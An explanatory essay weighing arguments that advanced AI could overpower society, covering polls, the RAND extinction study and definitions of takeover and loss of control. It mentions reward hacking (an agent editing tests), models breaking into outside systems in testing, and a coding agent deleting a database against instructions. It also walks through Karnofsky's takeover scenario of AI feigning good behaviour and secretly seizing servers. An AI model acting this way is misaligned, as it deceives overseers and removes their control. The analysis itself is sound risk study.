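# Could Advanced AI Overpower Human Society? The Popular Arguments and What They Assume

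## The two popular positions and where they part

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming or planning. Since the 1950s, some people who build or study AI have warned that it could one day take control of human society. Others have answered that this is very unlikely, or that people could stop it if it began. The dispute has a technical literature, but most people learn about it from newspapers, podcasts and films, which tend to present each side as a short story and leave out much of the reasoning.

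Pessimists tell three such stories. In the first, about arrogance, people hand AI more and more decisions because it makes them well, dismiss signs that it is not doing what they want, and discover too late that they cannot take the decisions back. In the second, about war, governments under attack give AI systems control of weapons and infrastructure, or the fighting wrecks the institutions that could have kept those systems in check. Either way, the survivors have little left to resist with. In the third, about a sudden jump, AI becomes so much more capable so quickly that the chance to act passes while companies and governments are still working out what has happened.

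Optimists reply that the outcome depends on how people respond, so a machine's intelligence isn't enough to predict it. They expect that people who saw an AI system turn against them would disconnect it, defend themselves with other machines and repair the damage, as they have after other disasters.

The technology journalist Carl Franzen gave a typical popular version of the reply in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argued that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that if he were wrong, people would still have many tools to fight back, including equally powerful AI systems on their own side. The first claim is about what an AI would want, and the second is about how people could respond. The second assumes that somebody has built very powerful AI that reliably stays on the human side, which is a large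 part of what the pessimists doubt.

### What the words mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, computers or accounts to work on a task over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent told to fix a faulty program may open files, run tests, search the web and try again for hours before anyone checks on it.

Superintelligence is AI that does far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. News reports often use a lower threshold. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Korea Times, 2026), for instance, defines it as the theoretical point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence. The difference matters because a system slightly better than one person at most tasks is not obviously a match for eight billion people and their institutions.

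Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. In a fairly ordinary case, developers reward a programming agent for passing tests, and it learns to edit the tests.

A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to people, against their will. Takeover and extinction could each happen without the other, though public argument often treats them as the same thing. AI systems could take control and leave everyone alive, and a group of people could use AI to kill on an enormous scale while no AI system was in control.

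The research group AI Impacts sets out many of the popular stories as numbered premises in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last edited in June 2024. In its version of the arrogance story, AI systems will become much more competent than people, so people will give them most decisions. The systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them. Once they make most decisions, humans will have lost control of the future, which is then likely to go badly by human standards. The list includes the counterargument that people do not usually lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its job. That is a fair point about calculators and route planners, but it is weaker for agents, which do not wait for instructions at every step.

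The version of the argument based on speed has a different weakness. As AI Impacts notes, it would count against a great many technologies, and it is unclear whether it identifies the ones worth worrying about. Fast change does leave people less time to review a technology, respond to problems and negotiate with each other, and at some pace these efforts would achieve almost nothing.

### An old fear

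The fear that machines will overpower people predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people already spent their lives tending them. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Although he expected the machines to treat people rather kindly, he recommended destroying every one of them.

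Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and the plot of a robot uprising, and it already contains two of the three modern stories. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers as cheap labour, governments turn them into soldiers, and the workers rise up and kill all but one human.

Mathematicians took up the idea soon after the first electronic computers. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an overview for the Associated Press, traces the debate to Alan Turing, who mentioned Butler when he predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that people might give a machine an objective that didn't quite match what they wanted, and that the machine might act too fast for them to correct the mistake. This is close to what researchers now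 call misalignment. Veiga summarises Wiener's warning as one about machines that seek their own objectives and that people cannot stop, which leaves out that people supplied the objective. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

Film spread the fear much further than the mathematicians had. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a ship's computer kills members of its crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American and Soviet defence computers join forces and rule by threatening to launch missiles, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war. People who dismiss the worry often point to these films. The likeness doesn't affect whether the worry is true, although a vivid plot probably makes a detailed scenario feel more likely than it is. The researcher who revived the argument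 in 2026 made the comparison himself, remarking in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the warning drew more than 125 million views.

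Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had no plans to resign, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the exchange at length. Hubinger said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Veiga misattributes the estimate to Coxon, and the summary above the report in The Korea Times misattributes it to Anthropic as a company.

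Both men limited their claim to future systems, which much of the later alarm ignored. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" at present, because current models could do serious damage by hacking but could not outsmart people on the scale needed to cause extinction. So the warning of September 2026 was mainly the story of a sudden jump. It also included some of the arrogance story, since Coxon called entering the race a "hubristic gamble", though he meant the arrogance of a few companies.

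Hubinger's figure expresses one well-placed person's confidence. There is no record of comparable cases to check it against, and his posts gave no calculation showing how the figure would change if, say, progress slowed. The figure is good evidence that the fear is sincere in at least part of the industry, and so are Coxon's posts. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, which makes it hard to call his posts a marketing stunt but does not make them correct. His claim about what "the people building AI" believe rests on what colleagues at two companies told him.

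Coxon accused the AI labs of less than many readers assumed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure on it but never called it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not make this kind of decision alone. In the Axios interview, which Mint summarises, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to do so to grow.

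By the time the posts appeared, several companies had disclosed over the summer that their models broke into outside systems during testing. The best-known case was OpenAI's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. At the end of July, more than 1,000 tech employees had also asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon in a personal capacity. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

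In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026), NPR asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, how disaster could happen. He answered that once AI systems are smart enough and people have trusted them with enough control over data centres, factories and weapons, nobody can recover from losing control of them. His argument requires both the intelligence and the trust, and it contradicts the optimists' claim that recovery would remain possible.

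Politicians disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause it and create a regulator, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime before further development, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). President Trump spoke of a conspiracy behind the alarm and argued that a slowdown would give China the advantage, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Franzen, who describes himself as a consistent Democratic voter, agreed with Trump on the narrow point of extinction, and thought people using AI against other people was a much greater danger.

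The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, reaches a more measured conclusion. Veiga quotes its central finding on loss of control, that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". The report found that current systems had begun to show some of the abilities an AI would need to escape control, but that these were still too weak for that to happen. It was published in February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so its assessment does not take them into account. "Ambiguous" means that informed people can reasonably reach very different probabilities from the same evidence, so the finding does not show that the risk is small.

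### Where the arguments part

If the experts see the same evidence, it would help to know which step of the reasoning divides them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which typically last two to three hours and whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable.

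They had language models do the reading. The models first condensed what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation and all other subjects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then worked separately through each summary and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the summary and settled the final one. Every premise received one of five labels:

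- factual, for what is or was the case
- forecast, for what will happen
- causal, for what leads to what
- evaluative, for what is good or bad
- definitional, for what a word covers

The models also added premises that a speaker's argument needed but the speaker had not stated. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these unstated premises.

The result was 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-run future. Koçak and colleagues classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, removed the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, and asked whether one speaker could hold both conclusions in each of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The answer was no for 82% of them. For those, the models searched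 for claims that contradicted each other and separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

The researchers checked whether any type of premise was overrepresented among the root disagreements by comparing each type's share of those disagreements with its share of all the premises in the paired arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
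|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would happen if it had those abilities. The small remainder of their disagreement is over definitions. They cite facts constantly but seldom contradict each other's, and they differ little over values, since almost everyone on both sides wants humanity to survive.

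As an example, the researchers compare Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. Each spoke to Fridman in a separate episode. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He argued that people have always developed defences against new technologies, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In his view, each person would have an AI assistant that works like a spam filter against AI systems built to manipulate people, and it would be at least as smart as those systems.

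Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing safety permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more, while it rewrites itself and hostile people tamper with it. Nobody has done this for any complex program. People can recover from a mistake in ordinary computer security, but not from one that causes extinction.

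Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions. The first is whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The second is whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems can make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether the long record of successful countermeasures applies to a failure that leaves nobody to devise one. Four further disagreements between the two men depend on the first question.

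LeCun and Yampolskiy are less directly opposed than a comparison of their percentages implies. LeCun defends the claim that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy attacks the claim that anyone can guarantee safety forever. People manage many risks, such as those from aircraft and dams, without being able to guarantee safety. Yampolskiy's stricter standard seems reasonable because he assumes there is no second chance. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether people could recover from a failure, which is also where Kokotajlo and the optimists disagree.

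Across the debate, pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 speakers). Their next most common argument was that technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. Optimists most often answered that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 arguments from 10 speakers) and that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed rather than evolved.

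One podcast cannot show how opinion divides among experts or the public. Fridman chose the guests, many of whom build or finance technology. The 87 and 106 are counts of conclusions, not guests, so talkative guests carry more weight. The material also spans eight years of rapid change. An optimistic forecast from 2018 is counted alongside a pessimistic one from 2026, so some of the apparent disagreement between the two camps may reflect when the guests spoke. The researchers state that they did not judge whether any premise was true.

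Another concern is the reliance on language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction. However, they checked the arguments only against the summaries, and they did not check the later step of sorting disagreements into types, on which the headline figures depend. An earlier project by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues provides some support. It brought opposing experts together for months of structured argument, and their differences also lay mainly in causal models and forecasts, with little convergence by the end.

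### What the public and AI researchers expect

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction many times since late 2025, and the answers range from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. Most of the figures here come from the organisations behind the polls or from press reports: Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, for the magazine The Argument; Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) for a survey Public First ran for Politico; and Android Central for one by Yahoo and YouGov. Franzen cites the Blue Rose Research poll. The Quinnipiac sample size comes from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, published by Al-Ahed News, a Hezbollah-run outlet.

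| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov (Android Central) | October 2025, Americans | Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Blue Rose (Franzen) | 9 September 2026, about 2,300 responses | Very or somewhat likely that advanced AI will eventually threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
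| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults online | Moderate risk, significant risk or near certainty that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Alarm probably rose somewhat after Coxon's posts, but events alone cannot explain the spread in the table, because the 53% dates from eight months before the 27%. Much of the spread must come from differences in wording and sampling. A person who thinks extinction very improbable can still be "very concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it. Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate risk", and only 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. The Blue Rose figure needs extra caution, because the firm is aligned with the Democrats and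 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polls.

People can also believe in the danger without treating it as a priority. In the June poll only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and Jain found that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, a fear closer to Franzen's than to Coxon's, and 33% chose autonomous agents.

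Poll respondents lean towards caution. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In Politico's poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred carrying on. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings of extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

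The best-known survey of AI researchers is older. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A separate group answered a version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more probable, so the experts' answers, like the public's, depend partly on the phrasing. The survey also predates the agents of 2026. Its question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer as one who expected people to live on without any say in their future.

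## What would count as overpowering human society

Optimists often offer the reassurance that people are too many and too scattered for anything to kill them all. This applies only to extinction, and doesn't address whether people might survive without any say in what happens.

"AI overpowers humanity" can describe at least five outcomes. Everyone could die. AI systems could rule people by force. People could keep their governments but permanently lose control of systems they depend on, such as power grids, banks or the internet. Civilisation could collapse without any AI system gaining from it. Or people could willingly hand over one decision after another until they had no way to take them back. These outcomes overlap and one can lead to another, but they require different things of an AI and leave people with different chances of recovery.

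Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat three endpoints as existential. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it, though they may be numerous and prosperous. Evidence for one endpoint is not evidence for another, and permanence needs separate evidence because a society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later. This strict standard may be impossible to meet in advance. It also excludes a loss of control that ends after two centuries, even though that would outlast everyone alive when it began.

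### Extinction and the RAND study

The best-known attempt to test the extinction claim is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy during the cold war. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that forecasters' probabilities were much use to policymakers, so they tried instead to work out how an AI could cause human extinction.

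The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They also ignored any outcome short of extinction, including the collapse of society.

They examined three routes, beginning with nuclear war. Nine countries hold about 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke blocking sunlight) would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

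The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless thought near-total lethality was possible in principle. The main obstacle for an AI would be reaching the communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that faster ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. Deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise this without international monitors noticing.

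The full report's verdicts, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), differ by route. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely, but could not rule it out. They called altering the climate a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, although they could not see what part AI would play in it. The study therefore supports its hypothesis less clearly than a reader of the headlines might think. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that the team merely could not rule out doesn't count against it.

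According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse

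An AI that lacked any of the four would fail. The last looks especially hard to achieve, because data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do much of the work of supplying them. Vermeer nevertheless thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

He concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, but that killing everyone would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. He opposed shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommended cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research.

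The number of humans and how widely they are spread is a strong argument against extinction specifically. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disaster that spared only one in a million would still leave some 8,000. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also calls total extinction a very high bar, even for several disasters combined.

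However, the arithmetic treats the survivors as a single population. If deaths fell evenly, a pathogen that killed 99.99% would leave one person in a town of 10,000, perhaps with nobody nearby who could grow food or treat an infection. In practice deaths would be uneven, and a remote island might escape altogether. A few such places would probably do more to keep the species alive than hundreds of thousands of isolated individuals. Human survival therefore seems to depend less on the number of survivors than on whether some working communities stay out of reach.

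### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND the following month. It objected that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of and, more importantly, that RAND had tested the wrong event.

People usually seize power by showing enough strength, and disabling enough of the opposition, that everyone else gives up. They rarely kill all their subjects. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000, and led the country to surrender. An AI that had won control in this way could later cause human extinction by any method and over any length of time.

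The ratio leaves out the people who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, but including them would still give less than one in a thousand. A more serious problem is that the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns. An AI would need machines, or people willing to work for it, to do the same. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. If AI systems took control everywhere, there would be no other countries left to defeat them.

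The difficulty of killing everyone at once is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of ruling them. Successful rule would also remove much of the protection that numbers and distance provide, because a regime with secure control can take its time searching for remote communities. The reply does not establish that an AI could win such control.

Whether extinction would follow is a separate question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives his guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, he puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

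Greenblatt's reasoning is mostly about how little AI systems would give up by keeping people alive. Systems that expanded industry without limit could make the Earth uninhabitable and kill people as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a year and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to spare people. Greenblatt attributes about 15 of his 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, about 4 to AI systems that actively want to kill people, and about 5 to killing during or just after the takeover.

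The largest of those contributions conflicts with RAND's first condition because it does not require an AI to aim for extinction. RAND found intent necessary for the three methods it studied, but it did not study what might happen to people under AI systems that already controlled the world's industry and didn't care about humans. Greenblatt's account of what could kill everyone depends on a takeover having already succeeded.

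John Clark Levin, who also disagrees with Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would probably fight back rather than stand by while industrial growth killed them as a side effect. Both men are guessing about systems that nobody has built. Still, if either is roughly right, a person could consistently believe that takeover is quite likely but extinction is not.

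### Rule by force

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already set the threshold below extinction in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he meant that all of us could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He excluded subtle manipulation and people becoming less well informed. Like RAND, he set aside whether AI systems would attack and considered what would happen if they did. Unlike RAND, he thought they could win without being more capable than people, mainly because there could be so many copies of them.

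In Karnofsky's main scenario, AI systems behave well for years while businesses and armies adopt them, and wait for a chance to act together. If people discovered this too early, they could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The systems would therefore try to obtain what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run computers and factories undisturbed and safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the systems might take over a company's servers while appearing to work normally. From there they would have to build, capture or disable enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.

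This is demanding, but it omits some of what RAND's extinction scenarios require. The systems would not need a goal of killing anyone. They could also rely on human maintainers, because people under their control could keep the power stations running. Nor would they have to reach every remote community, since villagers hiding in a forest could not necessarily retake a capital. Dispersal may help people survive under such a regime, but it may also make organised resistance harder.

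In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which people lose influence over civilisation's direction. A prisoner with good food and friends may be dominated without being greatly incapacitated. Bales also shows that people do not necessarily lose power when an AI gains it. Someone who gets rich by curing cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do the patients.

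He argues that forced rule would depend on AI capabilities falling within a fairly narrow range. Systems that were too weak could not impose it, while sufficiently strong ones might have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance, and so less reason to impose it. Even within that range, force might be a poor choice, because war harms even the winner and AI systems might lose less by buying what they wanted, as countries often do through trade.

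Bales's argument makes permanent slavery look less likely, but it doesn't show that a system indifferent to people would be safe. As he notes, very capable systems might change the world in dangerous ways without meaning to rule anyone, and a system that gained nothing from people would have one less reason to avoid harming them.

People could reverse forced rule more easily if the rulers still needed them. Human rulers rely on soldiers, police and workers, and many regimes have fallen when enough of them refused to cooperate. An AI regime that relied on human technicians would have the same weakness until reliable machines could replace them. Karnofsky's definition also leaves out duration. If AI systems confined people for a week before somebody cut the power, that might count as a defeat but not as a takeover, which requires lasting control.

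### Losing control of vital systems

AI systems could do great damage without governing anyone. The usual term for this is "loss of control", but its meaning varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control incidents, complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Under the broadest definitions, a chatbot that gets round one of its safety restrictions technically qualifies.

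The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also describes loss of control broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that loss of control in this sense has arguably already happened. They cite a coding system that deleted an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident falls well short of the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control.

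Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose grading incidents by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction.

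The three grades are useful, but the graph behind them has two weaknesses. The researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the graph does not distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one that does the same economic damage. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain, so the graph leaves out a prosperous world in which people had lost all influence.

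An AI would need much less to cause a bounded loss of control than to rule by force. It would need access to something important, permission to act on it or a way around needing permission, and a way to survive the first attempts to remove it. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on where people deploy an AI and what they allow it to do. They add that a malfunction could set off the loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment.

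People could probably reverse many losses of this kind if they had kept manual controls, clean backups and spare equipment. Otherwise, the outcome might depend on how long a country could function while it rebuilt. A large population would not protect against this, because everyone who relies on a power grid loses electricity at the same time. An irreversible loss would not necessarily kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions the complete marginalisation of humanity as one possibility, and says that such outcomes would continue indefinitely.

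### Collapse with no victor

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, contrary to what discussions of AI takeover usually assume. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Disruption alone can take this ability away. If AI systems wrecked food distribution and then stopped working in the blackout that followed, people would lose a great deal of control without any machine gaining it.

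Collapse therefore requires less of an AI than any other sudden disaster. The AI only needs to be in a position where the effects of its failure or misuse can spread faster than people can contain them. It does not need a plan, a wish to harm anyone or a way of surviving afterwards. A war between human governments that each relied on AI might have the same result.

RAND's method would count almost any such collapse as a failure to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, although another group of scientists predicts less smoke and milder effects. If the first estimate is right, about 3 billion people would survive and the species would be in no immediate danger of dying out, but this hardly seems reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability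 to respond to other threats.

A large, scattered population helps with recovery because it is more likely to include people who can farm, repair machines and teach. But Sienicki and Sienicki treat the survival of knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild as decisive, so two disasters with similar death tolls could lead to very different futures. Survivors would also find it easier to rebuild without a victor trying to stop them.

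### Giving up control by consent

In the remaining outcome, people give up control without any attack or breakdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure. The passive form requires the least hostility from an AI, which may only need to be useful enough that people keep choosing to rely on it.

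People can delegate without being disempowered. They already leave decisions to pilots, doctors and central banks while keeping ways to change the rules or replace the decision-maker. Sienicki and Sienicki place the danger at the point where people lose those options for good. Until then people can reverse the delegation, though this may get harder as they lose skills and dismiss the staff who used to do the work. Being numerous and widely dispersed does not help if nearly everyone has chosen to delegate.

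*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an AI that really shared their aims might increase their effective control over events. Not handing over decisions might then be a grave mistake. This is a reasonable objection to treating every handover as a loss, but it relies heavily on the AI being aligned and on people being able to tell, both of which are disputed.

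### Four hard cases

Whether a borderline case counts as overpowering human society depends on the definition. The table applies four definitions to cases that a newspaper might describe as AI taking over.

| Case | Defeat (Karnofsky) | Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Takeover | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs a network of hijacked computers | No | Yes, if removing it is extremely costly | No | No |
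| An AI runs one company | No | No | No | No |
| A dictator rules by means of AI | No, because a human is the victor | No | No | Yes, for nearly everyone |
| A government follows AI advice by choice | No | No | No | Only if it can no longer refuse |

Criminals have run networks of hijacked computers for decades. If an AI ran one with no human operator, it would be a rogue AI, and removing every copy might be very expensive. Yet the computers' owners would still be free people with a functioning government. Karnofsky treats hidden computing power as a step towards humanity's defeat because it would let AI systems recruit allies and develop weapons. A larger network would be more serious, and the extreme case would be a takeover of the internet, of the kind Amodei warned about. Even then, the AI would control people only if they could not disconnect or replace the computers.

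An AI that runs one company has some power over its employees, who follow its instructions. Bales considers an AI that becomes rich and hires people to work for it, and argues that this need not prevent them from living well and might even help. The company's employees can resign, its owners can appoint a new manager, and a court can stop it from breaking the law. These remedies would be much less effective if the company became the only supplier of electricity, or if the AI secretly controlled the owners' information. The important question is whether anybody can still dismiss the AI, which an organisation chart may not show.

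The dictator is a harder case for the definitions. The AI does exactly what he wants, so it isn't misaligned with him, and there is no loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense. Nor is humanity disenfranchised on Bales's definition, which counts the whims of a single human ruler as human influence. But that poorly describes the situation of the rest of the population. Chin and colleagues handle the case better because they treat control as relative to a particular person or group, which lets them say that the dictator has control and his subjects don't.

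Past dictators have all eventually died, and while in power they depended on officials and soldiers who could desert them. AI that replaced those subordinates would remove one of the main ways people have ended such regimes. The dictator might also lose control himself. If he could no longer understand the AI's reports, or could not switch it off without losing power, the dictatorship would start to become an AI takeover, possibly without anyone outside his inner circle noticing.

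On Chin and colleagues' definition, the government that follows AI advice might gain control, since it chooses its goals and achieves more of them, but it is doubtful whether it really chooses them. Bales notes that an AI could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe, and ministers who heard all their options from one system might approve its preferences while thinking they were their own. A legal right to refuse the advice would be worth very little if nobody remembered how to write a budget without the system, so it would be more informative to see what happened when the government did refuse. If officials could write a workable budget on their own, and voters could remove a government that relied on the system too much, people would still be in charge.

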